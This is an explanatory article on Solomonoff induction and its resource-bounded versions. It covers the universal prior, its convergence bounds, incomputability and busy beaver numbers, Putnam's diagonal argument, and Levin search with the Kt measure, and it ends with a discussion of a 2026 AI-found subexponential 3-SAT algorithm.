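# Resource-bounded inductive inference: what universal prediction costs in time and energy

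## What does Solomonoff induction compute, and what does it promise?

Inductive inference is the use of past data to infer what produced them and predict what comes next. In 1964 the American researcher Ray Solomonoff published a general method for it that uses computer programs as candidate explanations. Solomonoff induction, as the method is now known, considers every program that could have produced the data so far and averages their predictions, giving shorter programs more weight. In the long run it predicts almost as well as someone who knew the true probabilities from the start, but it needs unlimited computation. Resource-bounded inductive inference is the study of how much of the method still works when time, memory or energy is limited.

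An unknown source, μ, produces a sequence of bits one at a time. After each bit, the predictor gives a probability that the next one will be a 0. The source may follow a fixed rule, be random like a biased coin, or be anything in between. The restriction to bits matters little, since any computer file, such as a satellite image, a price history or a novel, is already a string of them.

### Programs and their weights

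Solomonoff induction starts with a universal machine, U, which is a fixed computer that can run any program. Legg (2008) points out in *Machine Super Intelligence* that an ordinary computer would qualify if it had infinite memory and never broke down. Once U is fixed, every program has a definite length in bits.

The algorithmic entropy of a string x, more often called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that outputs x on U and then halts:

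K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) compares a random thousand-digit number with a thousand 9s in a row. A one-line loop prints the 9s, but the shortest program for the random number has all thousand digits written into it. The random number therefore has far higher algorithmic entropy.

The programs must be prefix-free, meaning that no valid program is the beginning of another. U can then detect where a program ends without a special end marker, and the sum of 2^-length(p) over all programs is at most 1, so these quantities can serve as probabilities. Each is the probability of producing the program p by tossing a fair coin for each bit. For example, a particular 12-bit program comes up with probability 2^-12.

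Solomonoff's universal prior, M(x), is the probability that U, fed random bits in this way, outputs something that begins with x:

M(x) = sum of 2^-length(p) over all minimal programs p whose output begins with x

"Minimal" means that the program stops producing x if its last bit is removed, which prevents double counting. Unlike the programs in the definition of K, these need not halt. Legg gives the example of a tiny C program that prints 1s forever. A program for the digits of π would be at least ten times as long, so M gives the sequence of 1s a far higher probability before any data arrive.

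### A worked prediction

Suppose the data so far are x = 0101010101. Infinitely many programs produce output that begins with x. This example uses only the four below, with invented but plausible lengths.

| Program | Length (bits) | Weight (units of 2^-20) | Next bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print 01 forever | 12 | 256 | 0 |
| Copy out the bits written in the program itself | 18 | 4 | 0 or 1, half each |
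| Print 01 five times, then compute forever in silence | 19 | 2 | none |
| Print 01 five times, then 1s forever | 20 | 1 | 1 |

M(x) is the sum of the weights, 263 units. The programs that print a 0 next contribute 256 + 2 units, so M(x0) is 258, and those that print a 1 next contribute 1 + 2 units, so M(x1) is 3. The prediction is a conditional probability, found by dividing each of these by M(x). This gives 258/263, or about 98.1%, for a 0 and 3/263, or about 1.1%, for a 1.

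These add up to a little less than 100%. The missing 0.8% belongs to the program that produces no further output. M is therefore a semimeasure rather than a probability measure, because M(x0) + M(x1) can be less than M(x). Dividing M(x0) and M(x1) by their sum gives probabilities that add up to 100%. Solomonoff (2008), in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, preferred this normalized version because its error bound is smaller. Most later work uses the unnormalized version, which is easier to approximate.

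As the pattern goes on, the copying program gets longer with every bit and soon has little influence on the prediction. The programs that keep more influence are those that follow the pattern up to some position n and then break it. They must contain the number n, which takes about K(n) bits. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, proved a matching limit: on a computable sequence, the probability M gives to the wrong bit at position n is at most about 2^(2Km − K(n)), where Km is the length of the shortest program for the sequence. For a typical n, K(n) is at least roughly the base-2 logarithm of n, so this probability falls about like 1/n. At a position that is easy to describe, such as 2^40, K(n) is small and the probability partly recovers. This follows from the preference for short programs, because a rule that changes at a round number is simpler than one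 that changes at a random-looking number.

### The convergence theorem

Solomonoff proved the central result in 1978. The best possible predictor is the source itself, that is, someone who knows μ and quotes its probabilities. At each step, take the difference between M's probability for a 0 and μ's, and square it. Then add up the squares over the whole infinite sequence and take the average over the sequences that μ might produce. The theorem puts a ceiling on this total:

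expected total squared error ≤ (ln 2 / 2) · K(μ)

Here K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that specifies the source, in the sense of computing its probabilities.

The proof rests on one inequality:

M(x) ≥ 2^-K(μ) · μ(x), for every string x

With probability 2^-K(μ), the coin flips fed to U begin with the shortest program for μ. U can then use the flips that follow to draw a sequence from μ, and that sequence begins with x with probability μ(x). M(x) counts all the ways U can produce x, including this one, so it is at least 2^-K(μ) μ(x). Mathematicians say that M dominates μ.

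For two predictions of the same bit, the squared difference is at most half the relative entropy, which is the expected natural logarithm of the true probability divided by the predicted one. Along a sequence, these expected logarithms add up to the expected value of ln(μ(x)/M(x)) for the whole string x. By the inequality above, μ(x)/M(x) is at most 2^K(μ), so its logarithm is at most K(μ) ln 2, however long x is. The expected sum of the squared differences is therefore at most half of that, or (K(μ) ln 2)/2.

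*On the Existence and Convergence Computable Universal Priors* states the bound with an added constant because setting up U to draw samples from μ may take a few extra instructions. Legg avoids the constant by replacing the sum over programs with a sum of sources, each weighted by 2^-K. The inequality follows immediately for that sum, and the two priors agree to within a constant factor.

If a source's shortest program is 1,000 bits long, the total squared error over an infinite sequence is at most 1,000 × 0.693 / 2, or about 347. An error of 0.1 adds 0.01 to this total, so M can make about 34,700 such errors on average. An error of 0.5 adds 0.25, so M can make fewer than 1,400 of them. But 1,000 bits is only 125 bytes. For a source that takes a megabyte to specify, the same formula allows a total of nearly 2.8 million, which places no useful limit on the error over a few thousand observations.

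A stronger bound holds for deterministic sources, where the errors don't need to be squared. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* defines the error on each bit as 1 minus the probability M gives the correct bit, and shows that these errors sum to at most K(μ) ln 2. In the toy example, the 12-bit program ensures that M assigns a probability of at least 2^-12 to every prefix of 010101..., so the errors over the infinite sequence sum to at most 12 × 0.693, or about 8.3.

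The theorem doesn't determine when the errors occur. It guarantees that the average squared error over the first n bits is at most a constant divided by n. Solomonoff wrote that the errors in individual bits must shrink faster than 1/n, which is too strong if it means every bit, because doubt returns at easily described positions. Errors can also come late, as in Solomonoff's example of a questioner who asks about algebra until the predictor does well and then switches to linguistics. A source that covers both subjects has a longer program than one that covers algebra alone, so the bound was always larger than the early success suggested.

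Vitányi and Li, in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*, hold that the theorem is too weak to show that the predictions converge with probability 1, but *On the Existence and Convergence Computable Universal Priors* concludes from it that they do. The second reading is right about the difference between the two predictions, because a sum of squares with a finite expected value is finite with probability 1, and its terms must then go to zero.

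### Which sources count

The theorem assumes that the source is computable, meaning that some program can calculate its probabilities to any desired accuracy. The source can still be random; a fair coin, for example, has a very short description. Rathmanner and Hutter think the assumption rules out almost nothing, because every physical system we know of follows rules that a computer with access to random bits could simulate. But Sterkenburg (2026) argues in *Solomonoff induction* that calling the method universal on these grounds commits one to the view that nature produces only computable patterns, which he finds hard to evaluate.

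The same inequality also gives a guarantee without the assumption. Let a predictor's loss at each step be the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the bit that occurred. On any sequence, computable or not, M's total loss exceeds that of a computable predictor ν by at most K(ν) bits. So if a 1,000-bit program predicts the data well, M does nearly as well, with a total loss at most 1,000 bits higher. This guarantee is weaker, because every computable predictor may do badly on a given sequence.

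Sterkenburg also doubts that the theorem vindicates Occam's razor, the maxim that simpler explanations deserve preference. The proof requires only that every computable source have some positive weight. If any other positive weight w(μ) replaces 2^-K(μ), the same steps give a finite bound, half of ln(1/w(μ)). He is therefore right about convergence, but program length does have an advantage in the size of the bound. Rathmanner and Hutter note that any other reasonable choice of weights gives bounds that are about the same or weaker. This comparison holds only up to a constant that depends on U.

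### Which universal machine

The algorithmic entropy K(x) depends on the universal machine U used to define it. If U' is another universal machine, an interpreter placed in front of a program written for U' lets U run it. K(x) on U is therefore at most its value on U' plus the length of the interpreter. The same holds with the machines swapped, so the two values differ by at most a constant that depends on the machines but not on x, a result called the invariance theorem. With a 200-bit interpreter, the 1,000-bit source above might need 1,200 bits, and its error bound would rise from 347 to about 416.

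This is more reassuring if the machines are chosen before the data. For two fixed machines, the difference per bit of data goes to zero as the data grows. But if the machine is chosen after the data, the difference can be, in Sterkenburg's words, "literally anything". Rathmanner and Hutter concede that for any string, however complex, some universal machine gives it an algorithmic entropy of 1. They regard such machines as pathological and ask for a "natural" one, with a short interpreter on some agreed reference machine. They admit that nobody has agreed on the reference machine, and that choosing the most natural one would be circular.

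Solomonoff saw the dependence on the choice of machine as an opportunity. A researcher who knows something about the problem can build useful concepts into the machine, which shortens the program for the true source and lowers the bound. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) instead uses one agreed minimal machine and treats each person's prior knowledge as a separate input, whose influence appears explicitly in the bounds. This is tidier, but people still have to agree on the machine. Averaging over all universal machines doesn't remove the choice either, since *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows that averaging leads back to the same class of priors.

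The choice of machine adds only a fixed amount to the error bound for exact Solomonoff induction, but it can weaken the bound much more for an approximation. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) considers a predictor trained to imitate the universal mixture of one machine and tested on tasks drawn from the prior of another. The guarantee keeps the same form, but the factor multiplying the training error can be as large as 4^c, where c is the constant from the invariance theorem. This factor is about 10^120 for c = 200, so the guarantee is vacuous unless the two machines are very similar.

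### What the bound does not count

The 347 measures only squared error. Neither K(μ) nor M(x) depends on how long a program runs or how much memory or energy it uses. A 12-bit program has weight 2^-12 whether it prints its first bit after ten steps or after 10^30. Leonid Levin, who made much of Solomonoff's theory rigorous, later introduced a measure, Kt, that depends on a program's running time as well as its length. The sum that defines M includes programs that run arbitrarily long before they print x, so no machine can evaluate it exactly.

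## Why can no machine carry out Solomonoff induction?

To compute M(x) exactly, a machine would have to determine which of the programs still running will eventually print x. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Because of this result, known as the unsolvability of the halting problem, no machine can compute K or M exactly.

### Running programs longer and longer

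A machine can still search for K(x) by running all programs in parallel, a few steps of each at a time, and recording the shortest one so far that has halted with output x. The length of the recorded program can only decrease, and it eventually reaches K(x). But shorter programs may still be running at that point, and no general method can determine whether any of them will halt with output x.

A cleverer method can't get around this, because no program can compute K, the algorithmic entropy, for every string. Suppose a 10,000-bit program could. A few more instructions would turn it into a program that goes through all strings in order and outputs the first one with K above a million bits. The new program might be 11,000 bits long, but no program under a million bits can output that string, which is a contradiction.

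A machine can approximate M(x). Leike and Hutter (2015) describe how in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*. The machine runs all programs in parallel and adds 2^-length(p) to a total each time a program p finishes printing x. The total never falls, and it converges to M(x). But Solomonoff (2009) pointed out in *Algorithmic Probability* that for any finite running time, we have no useful upper bound on the remaining error.

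The toy example with the data 0101010101 shows how large that error can be. Suppose we add a fifth program, 10 bits long, that computes for 10^30 steps and then prints 01 five times, followed by 1s forever. Its weight is 1,024 units, against 263 for the other four together. Until it prints, the estimated probability of a 0 is 98.1%, and someone who stopped the machine after 10^29 steps would have no sign that this estimate would change. Afterwards M(x) is 1,287 units, of which 1,027 belong to programs that print a 1 next, so the probability of a 0 drops to about 20%.

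It can be hard to tell whether even a tiny program will stop. Solomonoff's example is a loop that halves a number if it is even, triples it and adds 1 if it is odd, and stops once the result is 4 or less. The loop had stopped for every starting number anyone had tried, but nobody knew when he wrote whether it always would.

### Busy beavers

In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó defined a function that measures how long short programs can run. The programs are Turing machines, the simple abstract computers of Turing's proof. A Turing machine moves along an endless tape, reading and writing 0s and 1s. Its next step depends on the symbol it reads and on which of its n internal states it is in. Radó's function gives the busy beaver number S(n), the largest number of steps that any n-state machine takes before halting when it starts on a tape of 0s.

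A program that computed S(n) could solve the halting problem for these machines by running any n-state machine for S(n) steps. A machine still running after that would never stop. Any computable upper bound on S(n) would also work, so S must grow faster than every computable function.

The five-state machine that runs longest before halting takes 47,176,870 steps. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found it in 1989, which established the number as a lower bound, but the proof that no other five-state machine halts later came only in 2024. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes the proof, which settles whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts and was checked with the proof assistant Coq.

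The numbers for six states need a special notation. 10↑↑n stands for a tower of n 10s, each the exponent of the one below, so 10↑↑3 is 10^(10^10). In June 2025, as Quanta Magazine (2025) reported, one contributor to the busy beaver project raised the lower bound twice within nine days. The bbchallenge wiki's *BB(6)* page credits the current record to this contributor, who goes by the name mxdys:

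S(6) > 10↑↑(10↑↑(10↑↑8.10))

The innermost tower has slightly more than eight 10s. Its value is the number of 10s in the next tower, and that tower's value is the number of 10s in the last. As of October 30, 2026, the project still had 608 six-state machines to settle, not counting equivalent ones. One machine, Antihydra, poses a problem much like Solomonoff's loop.

A six-state machine has 12 rules, which take only about 58 bits to write down. With an interpreter added, it becomes a program that U can run. The sum for M therefore includes quite short programs that run for longer than any physical computer could follow.

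### What "limit-computable" means

The arithmetical hierarchy ranks incomputable quantities by how far they are from being computable. M(x) is on the first level above the computable because it is lower semicomputable, meaning that a program can produce rising estimates that converge to it. If M(x) is greater than some number q, running the program will eventually show this, because an estimate will exceed q, but if M(x) is not greater than q, running the program may never show that.

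Predictions are harder because they are ratios such as M(x0)/M(x). Estimates of the numerator and denominator both keep rising, so the estimated ratio can go up or down, as it did when the fifth program printed. Leike and Hutter prove that the predictions are limit-computable, meaning a program can produce estimates that converge to the right value. They also prove that no program's estimates are guaranteed to approach the predictions only from below, or only from above.

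| Quantity | What a program can produce |
|---|---|
| K(x) | Falling estimates that reach the right value |
| M(x) | Rising estimates that converge to the right value |
| M's predictions, normalized or not | Estimates that rise and fall but converge |
| M without the programs that fall silent | For some universal machines, no estimates that are sure to converge |

The last row concerns programs that stop printing, like the 19-bit one in the toy example, which leaves 0.8% of the probability unassigned. Removing these programs from M to fix this would require knowing which programs print forever, which is harder than knowing which ones have printed x. Solomonoff's normalization avoids this difficulty by keeping the programs and only rescaling the predictions.

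If something is limit-computable, it has an "anytime" algorithm, which we can stop whenever we like to read off a preliminary answer. The answer is close to the right one if the program ran for long enough, but we don't know how long is enough. Leike and Hutter think an ideal of learning should at least be limit-computable, since an ordinary machine can't reach anything higher in the hierarchy. Hutter's AIXI extends Solomonoff induction to an agent that chooses actions to earn rewards. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that AIXI does not meet this standard by default, although a version that only has to choose nearly optimal actions does.

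### The diagonal argument

The philosopher Hilary Putnam published the best-known argument against universal prediction in 1963, a year before Solomonoff's theory appeared. He was criticizing Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, which sought formal rules for how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. Putnam required that such a rule be computable and that it eventually predict any computable pattern, and he proved that no rule can meet both requirements.

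Sterkenburg, in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, gives a simple version of the proof. Take any computable predictor p and construct a sequence to defeat it:

1. Compute the probability p gives to a 1 as the first bit.
2. If this is more than 1/2, make the first bit a 0. Otherwise make it a 1.
3. Show p the bits so far, compute its probability for a 1 as the next bit, and choose that bit by the same rule.
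4. Repeat step 3 forever.

The sequence is computable because p is. Yet p never gives the correct bit a probability above 1/2, however much data it sees.

Laplace's rule, a classic prediction formula, illustrates the construction. It sets the probability that the next bit is a 1 to (number of 1s so far + 1) / (number of bits so far + 2). The construction makes the next bit a 1 if this probability is at most 1/2, and a 0 otherwise. Before any data the probability is 1/2, so the first bit is a 1. The probability then rises to 2/3, so the second bit is a 0. It returns to 1/2, so the third bit is a 1, then rises to 3/5, so the fourth is a 0. The resulting sequence, 101010..., defeats Laplace's rule even though it is about the simplest pattern there is. A better predictor would learn this sequence, but the same construction would produce another sequence on which it fails. The construction also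 works under time limits, because the sequence takes only slightly longer to compute than the predictor's predictions.

Applied to M, the construction gives an incomputable sequence, because each bit depends on whether M's probability for a 1 exceeds 1/2, and no program can always determine that. The convergence theorem doesn't cover this sequence, so M's failure to predict it doesn't contradict the theorem. Leike and Hutter use the same construction to prove that M is incomputable. If M were computable, the sequence would be too, and M would give its first t bits a probability of at most 2^-t, because each bit at least halves the probability. But M gives every beginning of a computable sequence a probability of at least 2^-K, where K is the length in bits of the sequence's program. With a 1,000-bit program, these bounds would contradict each other at bit 1,001.

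Putnam's original condition was weaker than full computability, and Sterkenburg uses it to show that rising estimates of M's predictions can't exist either. If they did, we could build a sequence by adding 0s until the estimates show that M gives another 0 a probability above 1/2, then adding a 1, and repeating this forever. The estimate must eventually pass 1/2 each time, because M learns any sequence that continues with only 0s. The whole sequence is computable, so M should learn it, but M gives 0 a probability above 1/2 just before every 1.

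Carnap answered Putnam that an inductive rule doesn't have to catch every computable pattern. Putnam's example was a law under which the prime-numbered positions are red, and Carnap replied that no physicist would take such a law seriously. This is a fair defense of a method with limited aims, but not of a universal one.

Putnam thought that ordinary science escapes his argument. Scientists accept the first proposed hypothesis that fits the data so far, which works as long as somebody eventually proposes the right one. Sterkenburg objects that this leaves the hard part to whoever proposes the hypotheses. No program can list all and only the computable hypotheses, and a method of Carnap's kind would do equally well with the same outside help.

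The problem gets worse if the method must also judge general statements. Putnam wanted a language rich enough for all of empirical science, and Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, take this to include arithmetic. They examine a framework from 1982 in which every arithmetical truth has probability 1. A formula that defined these probabilities would also define arithmetical truth, which Alfred Tarski proved impossible. The probabilities therefore lie beyond every level of the arithmetical hierarchy. A weaker framework, based on what the axioms prove instead of what is true, allows probabilities within the hierarchy, but they are still not computable. By comparison, M is fairly close to computable, because it assigns probabilities only to strings of bits.

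### Powerful predictors have to be complex

No computable predictor can learn every computable sequence, and Legg proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) that a simple predictor can't even learn all the reasonably simple ones. His predictors output a definite next bit, and a predictor learns a sequence if it makes only finitely many errors on it. To learn every sequence that a program of up to n bits can generate, a predictor must itself have an algorithmic entropy of about n or more.

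The proof reuses the diagonal construction. For any predictor p, there is a sequence on which p gets every bit wrong, and p plus a fixed number of bits, c, for flipping its predictions is a program for that sequence. If p learns every sequence that has a program of up to n bits, any program for this sequence must be longer than n bits. Hence K(p) is greater than n − c.

Simple predictors can still learn some very complex sequences. One that always predicts 0 will learn any sequence that eventually becomes all 0s, even if it starts with a million random bits, but it will learn hardly anything else.

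Legg's limit is nearly exact, because a predictor he describes succeeds with about n + 2 log2 n bits. It contains h, the number of programs of up to n bits that print forever. To predict the next bit after k bits, it runs all programs of up to n bits until h of them have printed k + 1 bits, then picks one that agrees with the data and predicts that program's next bit. The wait always ends because h programs print forever, and for large k they are the only ones that get that far. For n = 1,000, h takes about 1,021 bits to write down. But no program can compute h for every n, so the theorem shows that the predictor exists but gives no way to build it.

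The sequences that demand such complex predictors are also extremely slow to compute. Legg proves that one short, fixed predictor learns every sequence for which some program prints the first n bits in fewer than 2^n steps, for all large n. The proof also works with a looser limit, such as 2^(2^n) steps. So the theorem doesn't show that patterns anyone could generate require a complex predictor. The short predictor is impractical, though, because at bit n it runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps, which can total about 5 × 10^30 steps at the fiftieth bit.

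Legg's last result limits what can be proved, much like Gödel's incompleteness theorem. If a consistent set of axioms could prove that some predictor learns every sequence up to complexity n, a program could search all proofs from these axioms until it found such a proof, and then output that predictor. The program needs only the axioms, some fixed code and the number n, which takes roughly log2 n bits, so the predictor would have an algorithmic entropy of about log2 n. But a predictor that learns all these sequences needs an entropy of about n. For large n this is a contradiction, so no such proof exists. Legg estimates that the limit begins at around n = 1,000 for reasonable choices of axioms and machine.

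Busy beaver researchers have found explicit machines that show a similar limit. The bbchallenge wiki's February newsletter, *TMBR* (2026), describes a 372-state machine that never halts, although the standard axioms for whole numbers, Peano arithmetic, aren't enough to settle whether it halts. Its rules fit into just under a kilobyte.

### Does incomputability matter?

Solomonoff gave his own version of the diagonal argument, but he thought the incomputability of his method was "of a very benign kind". Every computable method permanently misses some patterns. Approximations to M miss fewer as the search continues, and he saw incomputability as necessary for this improvement.

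He also argued that practical prediction needs a way to compare the models found so far and an estimate of their future errors, but never the distance to the exact M. The comparison is easy. A model's score is its length in bits plus the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it gives the data, and the lower score is better. A 300-bit model that gives the data a probability of 2^-200 scores 500, so it beats a 100-bit model that gives them a probability of 2^-500 and scores 600. Testing a model on data that were not used to choose it gives an estimate of its future errors.

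This is a good defense of approximation as a working method. If an approximation is run on the sequence designed to defeat it, the tests will at least show that it is failing, though they can't show that a much better model exists but hasn't been found.

Sterkenburg questions whether the method still deserves to be called universal. One argument for the name is that M does nearly as well as any possible prediction method. If the possible methods are the computable ones, M is not among them. A wider class, of methods with lower semicomputable weights, includes M, but a method has to deliver predictions, and M's predictions are not lower semicomputable. If we allow all limit-computable predictors instead, the diagonal argument applies again, because each of them fails on some limit-computable sequence. The same happens at every higher level of the hierarchy.

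He also objects to relying on approximations. Anyone who wants a prediction must stop the computation. If a computable rule decides when to stop, the rule and the approximation together form a computable predictor, which fails on some computable sequence. If no computable rule decides, no machine can carry out the procedure. Solomonoff's assurance of ever smaller errors therefore applies to a search that never ends, not to any predictor that issues a forecast after each bit.

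Sterkenburg also finds little guidance in the advice to approximate M, because any computable predictor counts as an approximation for a suitable choice of universal machine and time limit. This objection is weaker if people agree on the machine beforehand, but then much of the guidance comes from their reasons for choosing that machine. He adds a dilemma from the recent philosophical literature, that two defenses of Solomonoff induction don't work together. Defenders answer worries about the choice of machine by saying that the predictions converge in the long run, and worries about incomputability by pointing to approximations, but two approximations need not converge to the same predictions.

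*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* shows that a predictor can be close to the universal mixture on average but much worse on a single source. Suppose that, on data drawn from the mixture, the predictor's expected total log loss is η bits higher than the mixture's. Its extra squared error, averaged over sources according to their prior weights, is then at most a constant times η. On a single source μ, the extra error can be of the order of η · 2^K(μ).

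The large errors come after rare beginnings. If η is 0.001 and a sequence begins with bits that have probability 2^-30 under the mixture, the predictor can give every one of the next million bits a probability of 1/2. This adds less than 0.001 bits to the expected loss because data from the mixture so rarely begin this way. An approximation that is excellent on average can therefore be useless on a particular source with a simple rule.

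Even the average-case guarantee holds for a real machine only over a fixed number of bits. If η stayed finite over an infinite sequence, the total squared error on every computable source would be finite too, and by the diagonal argument no computable predictor achieves that. How small a machine can make η over a fixed number of bits depends on how much computation it can do.

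## How does Levin search share out running time, and what does it cost?

A machine with a limited number of steps has to divide them among its programs before anyone knows which ones are useful. If it runs each program to the end before starting the next, it may get stuck on one that never halts. In 1973 Levin published a schedule that avoids this and is as fast as any other method, up to a constant factor. It gives each program a fixed share of the running time, and the share halves with each extra bit of program length.

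Levin designed the schedule for search problems, in which a proposed answer is easy to check. Factoring a large number is one example, because multiplying the proposed factors shows whether they are right. In inductive inference, the machine can search for a program that prints the data so far. It compares each program's output with the data, and a program that passes can go on to print a prediction.

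### The search in phases

Levin search proceeds in phases, numbered i = 1, 2, 3 and so on. In phase i the machine does the following:

1. It runs every program p of length at most i for 2^(i − length(p)) steps, which must cover both the program's own work and the check of its output.
2. If an output passes the check, the search ends. Otherwise phase i + 1 begins, and each program starts again with twice as many steps.

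| Phase | Steps for each 10-bit program | Steps for each 20-bit program | Steps for each 30-bit program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,024 | 1 | none |
| 25 | 32,768 | 32 | none |
| 30 | 1,048,576 | 1,024 | 1 |

The number of steps in phase i is 2^i times the sum of 2^-length(p) over the programs p it runs. That sum is at most 1 because the programs are prefix-free, so phase i takes at most 2^i steps, and all the phases through phase i take fewer than 2^(i+1) steps in total.

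Now suppose that some program of length l solves the problem in t steps, including the check. It succeeds in the first phase that allows it t steps, which is the first i for which i ≥ l + log2 t. Rounding up to a whole phase adds less than 1, so the search ends within

4 · 2^l · t steps.

*The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) gives the bound as 2^l · t for a version that runs all programs in parallel and never restarts them. The restarts and the rounding account for the factor of up to 4.

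A 20-bit program that needs 1,000 steps gets only 512 in phase 29, but in phase 30 it gets 1,024 and finishes. The whole search takes fewer than 2^31 steps, or about 2.1 billion, which would take about two seconds at a billion steps per second. A 100-bit program with the same running time finishes in phase 110, and the bound rises to 2^111, or about 2.6 × 10^33 steps. At the same speed, that many steps would take about six million times the age of the universe.

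Levin search handles slow programs much better than long ones. If the 20-bit program needed a million steps instead of a thousand, the search would take about a thousand times as long. Adding ten bits to the program's length would have roughly the same effect.

### Length plus the logarithm of time

The number l + log2 t determines the phase in which a program succeeds, and Levin's measure Kt is its smallest value over all programs that output x:

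Kt(x) = min { length(p) + log2 t(p, x) : U(p) = x }

Here t(p, x) is the number of steps p takes to produce x. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016) point out in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* that a program p computes x in phase i exactly when its length plus the logarithm of t(p, x) is at most i. The search therefore first produces x in phase Kt(x), rounded up, after about 2^Kt(x) steps.

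Adding one bit to a program's length raises its score as much as doubling its running time. The 10-bit program that disrupted the toy prediction by running for 10^30 steps scores about 110, as poorly as the 100-bit program above. The 12-bit program that prints 01 forever scores about 16 if it takes twenty steps to print the first ten bits.

Kt is computable, although K is not. Once x has appeared in phase i, a program that has already run for more than 2^i steps can no longer lower the estimate of Kt(x), so the machine has only finitely many runs left to finish. This method takes exponential time, and it isn't known how much of that is necessary. *The program is still there* (2026) cites Brandt's 2024 proof that no linear-time algorithm can decide questions about the size of Kt. It notes that this result concerns computing Kt itself, which is a different problem from finding a program.

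### Optimal up to a constant

Suppose an l-bit algorithm solves every problem of size n in some class within f(n) steps, including the check. Levin search solves the same problems within 4 · 2^l · f(n) steps. The factor 4 · 2^l depends on the algorithm but not on n, so if the algorithm's time grows like n², the search's time grows no faster than n². This holds for every algorithm, including undiscovered ones. In *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories*, first published in 1984, Levin (2026) states the result in terms of Kt: trying candidate answers in order of increasing Kt, given the problem, is the fastest way to solve any search problem, within a constant factor.

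The main difficulty is the size of the constant factor, which is about 10^241 for an algorithm of 100 bytes, or 800 bits. Özkural (2015), in *Ultimate Intelligence Part II*, compares such numbers with the physicist Seth Lloyd's estimate that the universe has performed no more than 10^120 operations so far. Even if the right program ran in a single step, a search of 10^120 operations would be guaranteed to find it only if the program were shorter than about 398 bits, or 50 bytes.

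The 1,000-bit source from the convergence theorem is far beyond this limit, even though it can be learned from little data. The total squared error in predicting it is at most 347, but a search for its program could take more than 2^1000 steps. The error bound grows linearly with K(μ), while the search time grows exponentially.

The phrase "up to a constant" can hide even larger differences. Hutter discusses a simpler schedule, due to Ming Li and Paul Vitányi, that puts the programs in a numbered list. Program 1 gets every second step, program 2 gets every second remaining step, and so on, so program k runs about 2^k times slower than it would alone. The phased search is itself a program on the list, so the simple schedule is at most a constant factor slower than the phased search, and the two are equally good by the usual standard of complexity theory. But if the phased search takes 200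 bits to write down, its number on the list could be around 2^200, and the constant would be about 2^(2^200).

Schmidhuber's *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* quotes Levin's comment on this standard: "Only math nerds would consider 2^500 finite." The paper also describes a small-scale use of the same idea in which the constant is harmless. Someone who can't tell whether depth-first or breadth-first search suits a planning problem better can run both, giving each half the time. This takes at most twice as long as the faster of the two, plus some overhead.

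### A fast algorithm that nobody knew

The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about logic puzzles that was refuted in October 2026, shows how little optimality up to a constant can mean in practice. It concerns 3-SAT, in which a formula has n variables that can be true or false and a list of clauses, each with three alternatives, such as "x is true or y is false or z is true". The task is to find values for the variables that satisfy every clause. Checking proposed values is easy, but trying all combinations takes about 2^n steps. The hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, held that there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn).

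OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it with algorithms that their AI models had found. Lance Fortnow gives the running time of OpenAI's in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from a polynomial factor, it is

2^(C · n · log log n / √(log n))

for some constant C. The fraction log log n / √(log n) goes to zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for any c.

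The new algorithm is a program of some length a, so it has always been on the list that Levin search works through. It follows from Levin's bound that his 1973 procedure was already subexponential on satisfiable formulas, with an extra factor of about 2^a. The procedure was therefore a counterexample to the hypothesis on all such formulas, but for decades nobody could prove this.

The inference requires a program that outputs satisfying values, because a bare "yes" would not pass the check. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) and OpenAI's algorithm both count the solutions of a formula, which is enough to find such values. The program sets the first variable to true and counts the solutions that remain. If there are any, it keeps this value, and otherwise it sets the variable to false. It then does the same for each of the other variables in turn. After n counts, all n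 variables have values that together satisfy the formula. The loop adds only a few instructions to the program, and multiplying a subexponential running time by n leaves it subexponential.

Levin search would have been subexponential on these formulas even if the hypothesis had failed in a weaker way. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) explains that a refutation could in principle supply a different algorithm for each c without supplying one that works for every c. Levin search would be such an algorithm for satisfiable formulas, because it includes all the others and its bound holds for each of them. For every c, its time would be at most a constant times 2^(cn), apart from polynomial factors.

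If a formula has no solution, the search never ends, because no values pass the check. The search can't rely on a program that prints "no solution" either, since a useless program can print the same thing. Levin distinguished finding a solution when one exists from deciding whether one exists, and his result covers only the first. A deadline would solve the problem, because a search that used up its guaranteed time without success would show that there is no solution. But setting the deadline requires the length and running time of a fast algorithm, and anyone who has those can run the algorithm instead.

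Neither the new algorithms nor Levin search helps with formulas small enough to write down. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that the better version of OpenAI's algorithm tries all combinations on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, estimates that Anthropic's original algorithm overtakes the best older methods on general formulas at about 2^(2.2 × 10^12) variables. His improvements lower this to about 2^(8.6 × 10^9).

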